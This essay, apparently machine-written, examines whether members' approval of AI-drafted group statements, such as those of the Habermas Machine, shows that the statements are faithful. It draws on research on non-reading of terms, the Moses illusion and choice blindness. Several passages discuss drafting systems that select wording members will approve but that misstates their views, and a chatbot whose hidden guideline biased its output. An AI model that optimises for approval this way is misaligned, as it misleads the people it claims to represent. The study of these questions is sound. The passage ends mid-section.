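# Choice Blindness, Acquiescence and Anchoring in the Endorsement of Pre-Written Statements

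## What participant sign-off on a drafted group statement is meant to show

People often endorse statements that somebody else wrote, as when voters sign petitions, committees adopt minutes, or survey respondents tick "agree" beside a pollster's sentence. Psychologists have found several ways in which such approval can differ from what people think. Acquiescence is a tendency to answer "agree" or "yes" whatever the statement says. Anchoring is a tendency to adjust too little from a starting value or a draft when making a later judgement. In choice blindness, people are shown an answer they did not give as if it were their own and fail to report the mismatch, often while giving reasons for the answer they were shown.

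These findings now bear on group statements drafted by language models. A group statement is a text that expresses a group's shared view, and a language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. The model can draft the statement from what the members wrote or said. The convener is the body that runs the process, chooses the question and controls the drafting system. It usually asks the members to approve the draft as expressing their view, a step called the sign-off. A high approval rate is then taken as proof that the statement expresses what the members think, but whether it is proof depends on how people read and judge texts they did not write.

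### How an AI-drafted group statement comes about

The best-known drafting system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and tests of it on 5,734 adults living in the UK.

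Small groups, typically of five, considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member had five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The machine then used one language model to write sixteen candidate group statements and another, a "personalised reward model", to predict from each member's opinion how that member would rank them. It combined the predicted rankings by the rules of a ranked-choice election and returned the winner, repeating the whole procedure so that members had several statements to look at. Members had not yet voted, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers what they want at this stage without asking them.

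The members then rated how strongly they endorsed each statement and how good its argument was, and they ranked the statements. They wrote private critiques of the top-ranked statement, the machine drafted revised statements in response, and the members rated and ranked again. Finally, they chose between the winning first version and the winning revision. Each question took about fifteen minutes.

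Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and had been promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. In three further cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time.

The convener can influence a group statement through the choice of questions and the instructions given to the machine that drafts it. Tessler and colleagues had a model generate 10,000 questions and vetted them down to about 5,500. With a different prompt, their machine could instead bring out where a group disagrees. Instructions can also bias a text, as an experiment on a different system, xAI's chatbot Grok, shows. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a single guideline accounted for a pro-life bias in the contextual claims Grok wrote. When the experiment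 left out Grok's guidelines one at a time, the bias was no longer statistically significant without that guideline. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that slanted statements had changed their participants' opinions and found none, though a later analysis did report a bias in the machine's statements. Participants who sign off on a draft ordinarily don't see the instructions used to produce it.

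### The argument from sign-off

Suppose that 40 residents discuss a 20 mph speed limit near schools. A few are keen. More of them would rather leave the road alone but could live with the lower limit if somebody looks at it again after a year. A good draft would contain this sentence:

> Most of us would accept a 20 mph limit near schools if it is reviewed after a year.

Now suppose that the residents receive this one instead:

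> Most of us support a 20 mph limit near schools, to be reviewed after a year.

The two sentences share almost all their words, and both favor the limit. But in the first, residents accept the limit on condition that it is reviewed, while in the second they support it and the review is only a detail of the timetable. If the council adopts the limit and forgets the review, the residents' consent lapses under the first sentence. Under the second, they still support the limit, and the missed review is only an administrative delay.

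A faithful statement includes everything the members expressed and nothing else. The second sentence adds support that the residents never offered and drops the "if".

The case for trusting sign-off is that the residents would catch this. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The members read the text.
2. They compare it with their own view.
3. They notice any difference that matters.
4. They say so.

Participants' approval of a drafted group statement is taken to show that any differences between the statement and their views did not matter to them, and that the statement is therefore faithful. This reasoning is plausible, but each step is a factual claim about what people do when given a text, and researchers have tested every step.

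Sign-off is meant to show, first, that participants have read the statement, but many people agree to documents they have not opened. The Habermas Machine's protocol gives members a reason to read, because they must rank the statements and write a critique of the winner. Emailing 40 residents a link and an "approve" button gives them no such reason.

Comparing a draft with one's own view is a reliable check only if the view doesn't change in the process. Anchoring is a problem here, since a resident who starts from the draft may end up close to it. So is choice blindness, where people mistake somebody else's answer for their own and defend it. In Tessler and colleagues' study, participants said in 30.1% of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 66.6% they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought.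 Tessler and colleagues interpret this as successful mediation, and they have a decent argument for it, since groups who only rated one another's opinions, without machine mediation, did not converge. Still, if the draft shapes the opinion against which members check it, their agreement is weaker evidence of what they thought when they first wrote.

The comparison has another problem. Both sentences about the speed limit begin "Most of us". A resident knows her own opinion, but she can't tell what most of the others said if everyone wrote in private, as the Habermas Machine's participants did. The study's endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?", which is about the reader's own opinion of the text. A keen resident can honestly answer yes to the altered sentence because she does support the limit.

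Residents may not notice the swap of "accept" for "support", because readers are prone to the semantic illusion, the failure to notice that a word in a text makes it false or changes its meaning. The best evidence to the contrary comes from an experiment that Tessler and colleagues ran with 245 participants in 50 groups. After the members had written their critiques, they ranked revised statements from two versions of the machine, one that had been given the critiques and one that had not. They ranked the statements that took account of the critiques higher, even after the analysis controlled for length, so people do respond to whether a text takes in what they said. But these members could compare the versions and had just put their objections into words, while the residents see only one sentence.

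A resident may also notice the word "support", dislike it, and approve the statement anyway. Psychologists call this covert detection when the text is an altered version of the person's own answer. She may agree out of habit, or want to go home. She may also think she is the only one who minds. When most members of a group privately doubt something but each believes the others accept it, this is called pluralistic ignorance. Private rating removes some of this pressure, unlike a show of hands in a school hall. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, count it as an advantage of AI mediation that participants never deal with each other directly and so need not worry how their views will look.

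### How much an approval is worth

The four steps need not hold perfectly for sign-off to be useful. Some residents will skim and others will keep quiet, and the vote may still carry information. How much it carries depends on a comparison: approval counts in favour of a text only as far as members would have been less likely to approve an altered one. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

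L = P(approve | faithful) / P(approve | altered)

L is the probability that members approve the text if it is faithful, divided by the probability that they approve it if it contains a particular alteration. If they approve it, the updated odds that the text is faithful are the odds before the vote multiplied by L.

Suppose 36 of the 40 residents (90%) approve the statement, but 36 would also have approved the version with "support" in it. Then L is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, so the vote gives no evidence about whether the machine hardened acceptance into support. A sceptic who thought before the vote that there was a one in three chance of this should think the same afterwards. An approval rate of 60% would be much better evidence if only 20% would have approved the altered text, because L would then be 3.

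Adding voters does not solve this problem. If each resident is equally likely to approve either sentence, each approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product of those ratios is also 1, however many residents approve.

The ratio also depends on which alteration is being considered. If the draft had said that most residents oppose any change to the speed limit, many of them would presumably have objected, so their approval is decent evidence against an error of that size. But the same 36 votes give no evidence about whether the draft should have said "accept" or "support". A convener who reports the approval rate has reported only the numerator of the ratio. Finding the denominator requires showing readers a deliberately wrong text and counting how many approve it.

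There is reason to expect that members will often approve an unfaithful statement from a system like the Habermas Machine, because it picks the candidate that its reward model predicts they will rank best. If one of the sixteen drafts sounds warmer because it says "support", and the model predicts that the residents will rank it highest, the system selects it. An unfaithful draft therefore reaches the members mainly when they are likely to approve it. Training also favors statements that people like, since the team trained the reward model on participants' rankings and the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly.

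### The objection that endorsement is too weak a measure

Several critics hold that even if members read carefully and spoke up, their endorsement would not be enough to show that the text represented them. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) finds a recurring view in the critical literature on the Habermas Machine that participants must also be able to trace how their contributions ended up in the text, contest the result and reshape it. He gives an invented case of 200 people discussing urban transport, in which twelve argue for wheelchair-accessible vehicles and the draft mentions "inclusive design". The other 188 could all approve that draft, a rate of 94%, even though it omits the twelve people's main point.

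Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design reduces people to producing opinions and then rating them, alone and in private, while the system and its designers settle the questions. This may be too harsh, since members also write critiques that change the text, but a person who can only score the resulting statement has little control over it.

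Tessler and colleagues concede that participants may endorse a statement because they believe it came out of a fair process, even where it does not fully match their view. MINT's *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (2025) summarizes a letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants' trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. If some of them approved partly because a machine seemed impartial, that part of their approval would apply equally to an altered sentence.

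The Habermas Machine study gives a hint that people can endorse a statement more strongly without it being fairer. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than the human mediators' statements. When 155 outside raters compared the two, they found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings showed no statistical difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. That is a null result from a modest number of raters, and I would not rely on it heavily. Length also affected endorsement, and the machine's statements were longer (about 126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after controlling for length.

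Besides asking participants for their endorsement, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers and used it to place the text on a line between "yes" and "no" to the question. By that measure, the first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching the minority's average share of 29%, and the revised drafts gave them 0.36. This evidence about representation doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but it is coarse, because "would accept if reviewed" and "support" both fall on the "yes" side of the line.

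*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) scores AI summaries of public deliberation on four separate dimensions. Two of these are representativeness, which is how well the summary captures an individual's opinion, and policy approval, which is how suitable the summary seems as a basis for decisions. A summary can score well on policy approval and badly on representativeness.

Tessler and colleagues, who developed the machine, warn in their 2026 essay that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance. Such a statement could win nearly everyone's approval and still be unfaithful, because it claims less than the members expressed. They add that with 1,000 opinions behind a statement, it is already hard to tell whether the model invented some of them. In a group of 40, a resident could check by reading the other 39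 opinions in an evening.

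## Agreeing without reading

The argument from sign-off depends on members reading the text they approve. People agree without reading when they approve a text they have not opened, or have had on screen too briefly to take in most of its words. Careless reading is a separate failure, in which a person looks over an altered sentence without noticing the change. Researchers can usually tell the two apart by how long the text was open, since nobody can read 4,000 words in half a minute.

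### Terms of service, licences and privacy policies

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students believed that their university was working with the company, according to PCWorld's *Goodbye firstborn children*. The sign-up page used a clickwrap, a button for agreeing to the privacy policy with a link to the policy beside it, and 74% of the students pressed the button without following the link. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read.

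The students could not skip the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and the median was 14 seconds. Under the terms, NameDrop would pass users' data to the US National Security Agency and to employers, and would take each user's first-born child as payment. About 93% of the students accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, repeated the experiment with 500 American adults aged 50 and over, using data from June 2017. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney within six months, at their own expense. The results were similar, with 77.6% skipping the privacy policy and 83.4% accepting the terms. When asked about their concerns, four of the 500 participants mentioned the kidney.

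The "missed" figures are probably a little high. Participants thought they were evaluating a site before its launch and knew they could delete the account afterwards, so someone who saw the kidney clause and took it for a joke might not have listed it as a concern. The reading times don't have this weakness. The median older participant spent 32 seconds on the 4,741-word terms, which would take 16 to 27 minutes to read at normal adult speeds of 175 to 300 words a minute.

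Among the older adults, refusing the terms was also poor evidence of having read them. 83 people refused but only four mentioned the kidney, and those who refused had spent no longer on the text than those who accepted. In the student experiment, however, those who declined had spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms than the others.

Asking people whether they read a text is not a very reliable way to find out. The older participants said they spent more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined, but those who opened NameDrop's spent an average of 70 seconds on it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a report for the UK government, collects surveys in which anywhere from 1% to 65% of people say they read such documents. It also found estimates of the share who open them ranging from under 1% to roughly 20%.

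The lowest rates come from shoppers who did not know that anyone was studying whether they read licences. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, analysed browsing records from January 2007 for 45,091 households that visited the websites of 66 software companies. They counted a licence agreement as opened if its page stayed on screen for at least one second. Shoppers opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers, or 0.05%. The median time on the page was 29 seconds, while the average licence had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read. Even among people who went on to the checkout, only about two in a thousand had opened the licence. The later published version, which covers 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, reports the same rate of one or two shoppers in a thousand.

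Their sample included only sites where buyers could ignore the licence, so it shows how rarely people go looking for a text. More people will look at a statement if the convener puts it directly on the page. Steinfeld (2016) tested the difference with eye-tracking, in which a camera records where on the screen a person looks. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that, in this study, almost 80% of the 64 participants who saw only a checkbox and a link ticked the box without following the link. Other participants saw the 451-word policy itself and spent close to a minute on it. Even people at the fast end of the normal range need a minute and a half to read that much, so most of these participants probably looked at the text without finishing it.

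### Medical consent forms

Patients have more at stake than software buyers, but they too often sign without reading. *Interactive Informed Consent*, which compares interactive consent procedures with paper ones, summarises a study by Baren and colleagues in a hospital emergency department. Of 1,312 people who agreed to take part in a survey on violence between partners, only 53% read the two-page consent form, and most of those spent less than a minute on it. A research assistant had already described the study aloud, which made skipping the form more reasonable. But relying on a spoken description can also fail. In a 1982 study of patients enrolled in research at US veterans' hospitals, 28% did not know they were research subjects, although their signed consent forms were on file.

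García-Álvarez and García-Sánchez (2024), in *Readability and Comprehension of Anesthesia Informed Consent Forms*, found that 44.2% of patients awaiting anaesthesia in a Spanish hospital chose not to read the consent form, mainly because they had already had surgery with the same technique. A resident who sat through the discussion of the speed limit has a similar reason to skip the statement, because she thinks she already knows what it says. She will usually be right, but she is approving what she remembers of the meeting rather than the text.

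More than half of the Spanish patients (53.3%) did not fully understand the form. *The reality of informed consent*, a systematic review by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), likewise found that patients' understanding of the basic components of consent is limited. People can do much better when their task is to read. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 Romanian study, participants averaged 6.81 out of 8 on questions about a standard consent scenario, though the questionnaire has no validated pass mark.

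### Why skipping a text can be reasonable

Economists and lawyers who write about contracts generally treat not reading as a sensible choice. A person has reason to read a text before agreeing to it when

q × V > c

where q is the probability that reading will change what happens, V is what that change would be worth to her, and c is the cost of reading, mostly time. For a software licence, c is about ten minutes and q is close to zero. The clauses cover events that will probably never occur, and the buyer can't negotiate them anyway. She can also hope that other people will read the licence and complain, which would spare her the trouble.

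Bakos and colleagues set out to test the informed minority hypothesis, which holds that a few careful readers protect everybody, because a seller who can't tell readers from non-readers must offer decent terms to all. The number of readers needed depends on what decent terms cost. Suppose they cost the seller 20% of the price, and every reader who finds bad terms walks away. Offering decent terms then costs as much as losing 20 sales in every 100, so it pays off only if at least 20 in 100 shoppers read the terms. That is about 200 times the readership Bakos and colleagues observed.

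They also found that shoppers opened licences more often on the sites of smaller companies and of firms offering free software, which buyers may find a little suspect. People seem to read more when they trust the source less. This is a problem for conveners, since a respected council or university may get less scrutiny of its drafts than an unknown one would.

### What carries over to a group statement

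A group statement takes much less time to read than a software licence. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged about 126 words, which take 25 to 43 seconds to read at normal speed. V is probably higher, because the text is about the reader's own view and a council may act on it. And q is not negligible, because members' critiques lead to a revised draft in the Habermas Machine's protocol. The reading rates for software licences therefore shouldn't be applied to sign-off, and far more than two members in a thousand can be expected to read a short statement that appears on their screen.

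But q is still small for any one member. If the convener needs only a majority, a single vote among 40 will almost never decide the matter, and each resident can leave the checking to the other 39. Checking is also more work than it looks. Comparing the words "most of us" with the other 39 opinions, at up to 200 words each, could mean reading 7,800 words, about the length of the NameDrop privacy policy that three quarters of the older adults skipped.

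A more hopeful version of the informed minority hypothesis applies here, because one careful resident who writes to the council could be enough to get the sentence corrected. If each of the 40 residents independently reads the statement with probability r, the chance that at least one reads it is 1 − (1 − r)^40. That chance is about 8% at the rate for software licences (0.2%), 87% at a rate of 5%, and nearly 100% at a rate of 20%.

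This works only if the convener treats an objection as a reason to look at the text again. A seller loses money whenever a reader walks away, but each objection lowers the convener's reported approval rate by only 2.5 percentage points. Suppose ten of the 40 residents read the version with "support" in it and the other 30 approve it without looking. If five of the ten object, the approval rate is 87.5%. With the faithful sentence, perhaps one reader would object for other reasons, and the rate would be 97.5%. Both rates look like strong approval, although only 50% of those who read the "support" version approve it, compared with 90% for the faithful one.

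People who read the terms may still not object to them. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that software shoppers who opened the licence were equally likely to buy whether or not its terms favoured the seller.

### What would raise the share of readers

Shortening a text seems to help, at least when the result is very short. In *Bolder is Better*, Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021) tested privacy notices of fewer than 60 words in a made-up fitness app with 2,274 members of a German online panel. People remembered the notices better when the app displayed them openly than when it put them behind a link, especially when the notices described risky practices. The gain is less clear with longer documents. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, roughly half of each group said they had read at least half of their form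 (46.6% and 53.2%, not a statistically significant difference).

Payment by the task creates the opposite incentive, because a panel member who skips the text earns the same fee in less time. The German panel paid €0.60 for about six minutes. Ebert and colleagues excluded 442 of the 2,844 people who started, because they finished implausibly fast or failed a question that checked whether they were reading. Their results describe the people who remained, whereas a convener who recruits from such a panel and counts every approval makes no such exclusions.

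A reward for reading helps only if people know about it. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz describe how the software company PC Pitstop offered a reward in its licence agreement to anyone who read that section and got in touch. Four months passed before a user claimed the $1,000 prize.

Forcing people to look at a page does not make them read it either. Students had to view NameDrop's terms of service, and half of them left the page within 14 seconds. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* reports logs of about 2,500 people installing software, who spent a median of six seconds on a licence screen they could not avoid. This is weaker evidence because it comes from a usability firm's blog post. Marotta-Wurgler found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it.

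A convener could require members to scroll to the end, or lock the "approve" button for 40 seconds. This would stop the fastest approvals, but members could still wait without reading. *Designing for understanding* (2026), an eye-tracking comparison of three page layouts for privacy policies, found that layout changed where people looked but didn't reliably improve what they understood. Understanding was associated with sustained attention, which a timer can't ensure. Procedures such as teach-back, in which people explain the text in their own words, demand more of the reader.

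### What a member who skims can vouch for

A resident who presses "approve" in the email without opening the statement can vouch only that she received it and trusts the council enough not to look. She would have approved the version with "support", and quite possibly one with terms she strongly opposed. Since she didn't read the statement, her vote has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between the actual wording and any altered version.

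A resident who skims the statement for two seconds does somewhat better. She notices "20 mph", "schools" and a verb that sounds favourable, so she can vouch for the statement's subject and general direction, but not its exact verb or the condition it contains.

The residents who skim are also unlikely to be a random sample. Someone who drives the road every day, or whose child walks along it, has more reason to read to the end than someone who would rather leave the limit alone but could live with a lower one. If interested people read more carefully here, as they seem to elsewhere, lukewarm residents will skim more than keen ones, and the altered sentence drops the condition that mattered to the lukewarm group.

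## Missing a change of meaning in text one has read

Residents who read the whole speed-limit statement can still miss a wrong word in it. This failure is called the semantic illusion, and it happens even to people who have understood a text well enough to respond to it.

The best-known example comes from Erickson and Mattson, who in 1981 asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most answered "two", although in the Bible Noah takes the animals aboard. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007), a thesis that reviews this research, reports that 81% of participants missed the wrong name. Three similar questions fooled fewer people, and *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) puts the average for all four at 52.3%. Erickson and Mattson had told participants in advance that some questions might be distorted.

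### Ruling out ignorance, misreading and politeness

A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the illusion. Erickson and Mattson tested people's knowledge afterwards and counted an error as an illusion only if the person knew the right name. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran a similar check with 200 American online participants, who answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Participants answered 54% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, and 52% when the analysis left out every question on which a participant didn't know the correct name or term.

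Reminding people of the facts barely helps them notice distortions. In 1991 Reder and Kusbit had some participants study the relevant facts before seeing the questions. Those participants missed 31% of the distortions, compared with 35% for participants who had not studied, according to a table in Büttner (2002), *Moses and the Ark*.

People do not simply misread the name, either. Erickson and Mattson's participants read the questions aloud, so they had said "Moses" themselves. Reder and Kusbit timed how long people spent on each word, and Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) point out in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* that, if anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed it than when they caught it.

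People seem to miss the mistake in a distorted question, rather than notice it and politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to ignore any errors and answer the gist, and told others to say "can't say" whenever a question was distorted. If people were noticing the errors and then overlooking them, reporting them should have been easier, but the participants who answered the gist were faster and made fewer mistakes. Bohan adds that people in such experiments seem genuinely surprised when somebody points out the word they missed.

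### Where to bury the survivors

The illusion also occurs when people aren't confusing two names. In 1993 Barton and Sanford gave people a short text about an air crash and asked where the survivors should be buried. According to Büttner's table, 60% noticed that survivors are alive and don't need burying. Only 17.5% noticed when the question replaced "survivors" with a word such as "injured" or "wounded", which implies that the people are alive but doesn't state it as "survivors" does.

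Detection depends heavily on the scene. In another of their experiments, between 26% and 46% of people caught the error when the accident was a plane crash, and between 73% and 93% when it was a bicycle crash. People expect deaths after a plane crash, so a question about burial seems natural. Detection also fell, from 76% to 49%, when the text included information that helped readers decide where to bury people. Readers who already had a sensible answer had less reason to check whether the question made sense.

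### Matching a word to what one expects

Kamas and colleagues explain the Moses illusion by partial matching. A person who reads the question recalls what she knows about the ark, including that a man from the Old Testament took two of every animal aboard. She then compares the features of the word she read with those of the word that belongs there. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament leaders who received messages from God. If enough features match, she accepts the word and answers the question.

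This is a useful way for memory to work, because questions rarely use the exact words in which people stored the information, and a system that required a perfect match would usually fail. However, it also means that people miss some wrong words.

On this account, people miss a substitution when it shares many features with the original. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, almost everyone noticed. In van Oostendorp and de Mul's study of Dutch statements, participants missed 29% of closely related substitutes (such as Moses for Noah) and 16% of less related ones (such as Adam for Noah). Kamas and colleagues also found that people miss fewer distortions when reminded of how the two terms differ. Their participants missed 42% after an unrelated question, 41% after a question about something Moses and Noah have in common, and 30% after a question about something that set the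 two terms apart, such as which sea Moses parted.

### Understanding a sentence well enough

Partial matching deals with one word at a time, while the "good enough" account concerns what a reader takes from the whole sentence. Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue that the goal of the language system is to represent what somebody said well enough for what the listener wants to do next, usually to give an appropriate reply, rather than accurately and in detail. Other researchers call the same tendency shallow processing.

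Much of the evidence comes from sentences that people understand only roughly and get wrong. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", many people say that Anna dressed the baby, although grammatically, she dressed herself. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that people should ignore every head injury, but readers often paraphrase it as advice to take them all seriously. They seem to replace the literal meaning with what a sensible person would have meant. Readers can also leave part of a sentence's meaning undecided. "Every kid is up a tree" could mean that the kids share one tree or that they are in different trees, and most readers never need to decide which.

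The account implies that readers will miss changes that make no difference to what they are doing with the text, and changes that they unknowingly correct from general knowledge. Bohan reports that nearly 90% of people answered "yes" when asked whether a man can marry his widow's sister. A man with a widow is dead, but the question sounds like one about marrying an in-law, and people answer that question instead.

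### Where the sentence puts its emphasis

The structure of a sentence can direct a reader's attention to a particular word. In 1988 Brédart and Modolo asked French speakers to judge statements as true or false. When the statement began "It was Moses who took", 9.2% missed that it should have said Noah. When it began "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took", 34.1% missed it.

Kamas and colleagues doubted that emphasis had made people read more carefully. Brédart and Modolo had not included matching statements with the correct name, so their participants may just have become suspicious of whatever came after "It was". To separate the two explanations, Kamas and colleagues put the critical word in capitals in both distorted and sound questions. Averaged over two experiments, the capitals cut misses from 34% to 25%. They also raised the false alarm rate (the share of sound questions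 that people called distorted), which went from 4% to 9% in the first experiment. People had become somewhat better at spotting errors and also more inclined to suspect them.

Both effects bear on how strongly an approval indicates that a question is sound. If "can't say" counts as an objection and any other answer as an approval, participants in that first experiment approved 96% of the sound questions and 52% of the distorted ones when there were no capitals, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 (0.96/0.52). With capitals the figures were 91% and 38%, a ratio of about 2.4, so emphasis made an approval better evidence, though still not strong evidence.

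Capitalizing a word also requires knowing in advance that it might be wrong. Kamas and colleagues tried a more general remedy, telling some participants not to answer the questions and only to look for distortions. These participants took longer over each question but were not reliably better at telling distorted questions from sound ones, and they still missed 38% of the distortions.

### Reading a passage twice

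Text-change experiments are closer to sign-off than the Moses question is, because readers check a text against another text instead of against general knowledge. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (Sturt, Sanford and colleagues, 2004), people read a passage, saw it again, sometimes with one word changed, and said whether they noticed a change.

*Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*, by Sanford, Sturt and colleagues, includes a passage about an arrest. One sentence reads "It was the man with the hat who had been arrested", and on the second showing "hat" becomes either "cap" or "dog". The opening sentence sets the emphasis. If it describes everyone wondering which man had been arrested, the man with the hat is the answer the reader is waiting for, but if it describes everyone wondering what was going on that night, he is one detail among several.

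Readers noticed the large change more often than the small one, and changes to emphasised words more often than changes elsewhere. The two effects interacted. The researchers infer that people keep the meaning of an emphasised word in enough detail to tell a hat from a cap, but keep only a rough meaning for the rest. Bohan gives another example from this line of research, in which readers were less likely to notice "finished" becoming "completed" than "finished" becoming "started".

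A related experiment by Koh and colleagues, which Bohan also describes, changed who had done something. Participants, who knew to look for changes, read that John and Mary went to an Italian restaurant and that "they" did something there. On the second showing, "they" became "he" or "she". When the sentence was about enjoying the food, 44% noticed. When it was about asking for a table, which one person does on behalf of both, 38.7% noticed.

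Readers sometimes do better. In one experiment in *Change detection*, English speakers read pairs of sentences in which "flower" could change to "plant", "rose" or "prince", and they caught nearly all the changes, including the close ones. Bilingual participants, who read the first sentence in English and the second in French, caught changes better when the word was emphasised and when its replacement was unrelated. A single sentence may be easier to hold in mind than a passage. If so, people are more likely to notice a change of meaning in a one-sentence group statement than in one as long as the Habermas Machine's.

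### Whether payment helps

If people miss errors because they don't try hard enough, paying them to be careful should help. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two experiments with 613 students. In the best-paid condition, students earned 30 cents for each correct answer, lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for choosing "don't know". They could make up to €12 on top of a €4 fee.

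Out of 20 distorted questions, unpaid students answered an average of 8.92 as if nothing were wrong, and the best-paid students answered 7.78 that way. Speckmann and Unkelbach estimate that preventing one such answer cost about €4. Even this small gain came mostly from students skipping more questions. They correctly identified 8.75 distortions without payment and 9.13 with the highest payment, a difference that was not statistically significant.

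Twelve euros is a small sum, and larger sums might do more. The closest evidence concerns other errors of judgement. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. People took 40% longer to respond and did only slightly better, if at all. In a small experiment by Krusche, Kraft and colleagues, 72 people took a general-knowledge quiz in which the computer reversed four of their answers. The prospect of leaving early did not raise the share who noticed.

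Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that laziness plays a minor part in these errors, and that even people who are trying give the usual answer when a question contains enough matching material. If a convener offered members a bonus for careful reading, they should therefore hesitate more but catch few additional changes in meaning.

### Close substitutions in a group statement

Readers are less likely to notice a substituted word the closer its meaning is to the original's, and subtle framing consists of close substitutions. Many are harmless, such as replacing "finished" with "completed". They cause problems when the two words are similar in most respects but differ in one that has consequences. In the speed-limit statement, for example, "would accept" a limit "if it is reviewed" became "support" a limit "to be reviewed".

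If the partial-matching account is right, most readers will miss the change, because "accept" and "support" are both ways of being in favour, and the number, the schools, the review and the year all match.

On the good-enough account, whether a resident notices the change depends on what she is reading for. If she wants to know whether the council will hear that the limit can go ahead, she gets the same answer from both sentences. Even a resident who cares about the review will find it mentioned, and may not notice that it is no longer a condition.

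Emphasis doesn't help her much either, because the review comes at the end of both sentences, in a subordinate position. In a 1987 experiment by Baker and Wagner, listed in Büttner's table, people caught 88.9% of false claims in main clauses and 81.1% in subordinate ones. A drafter could make the condition more prominent by writing "Only if the council reviews it after a year would most of us accept a 20 mph limit near schools." But here the machine writes the draft, and if it has dropped the condition, it will not put it at the front.

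A dropped "some" is harder to catch:

> Some residents worry that drivers will cut through Mill Lane.

> Residents worry that drivers will cut through Mill Lane.

Every word in the altered sentence also appears in the original, so a reader who checks each word against her memory will find no mismatch. The good-enough account also suggests that she will miss the change, since "residents" leaves open how many, much as "every kid is up a tree" leaves open how many trees, and she can follow the worry about Mill Lane without deciding how many. Emphasis can't help her notice the change, because the deleted word isn't there to be stressed. Text-change experiments usually swap words and rarely delete them, so applying the three accounts to a deletion is an extrapolation, but they all suggest the same result.

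The accounts disagree more about the third pair:

> Most of us are concerned about speed cameras near the school.

> Most of us are opposed to speed cameras near the school.

Both phrases express a negative attitude, so partial matching would let many readers miss the change. But they differ in more than strength, since a person can be concerned about cameras, perhaps because of who will see the footage, and still want them installed. On the good-enough account, whether readers notice depends largely on how the discussion went. If it consisted mostly of complaints, "opposed" fits the scene as well as burial fits a plane crash, and readers will infer the opposition themselves. If several people had argued for cameras with safeguards, the word should seem wrong. Emphasis should also help readers notice the change, because "opposed" carries the main point of the sentence. Residents would probably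 catch this change more often than the other two.

### From trivia to one's own opinion

Most of these experiments used trivia questions or short stories, whereas a resident reading a group statement is checking it against her own opinion. She may well do better, because she knows her opinion better than anyone else does, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite research in which expertise in a subject weakened the illusion. She may also care more about the speed limit than students care about the ark.

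Other differences make a change harder for her to notice. Participants in these studies usually knew that some of the items would be wrong, and often half of them were. A resident who trusts the council has no such warning, and in Bohan's experiments, instructions affected how many errors people reported. The question about the ark also has a definite right answer, Noah, while a resident's opinion of a speed limit may never have been definite enough to settle whether she "accepts" it or "supports" it. Experiments on choice blindness are closer to her situation because they test people on their own answers.

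## Choice blindness and the defence of answers one did not give

To test for choice blindness, psychologists ask people a question, secretly change the answer and hand it back as their own. In the semantic illusion, someone who misses "Moses" has overlooked a conflict with a fact about the ark. In a choice blindness experiment, the altered answer is usually a sensible one that other people give, and it is wrong only as a record of what this person answered a few minutes ago. To notice the change, she has to remember her answer, or ask herself the question again and see whether she still gives the same one, because general knowledge won't reveal it.

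Choice blindness also differs from persuasion because the participant supplies all the arguments for the new answer herself. The experimenter only presents it as her own and asks her to explain it.

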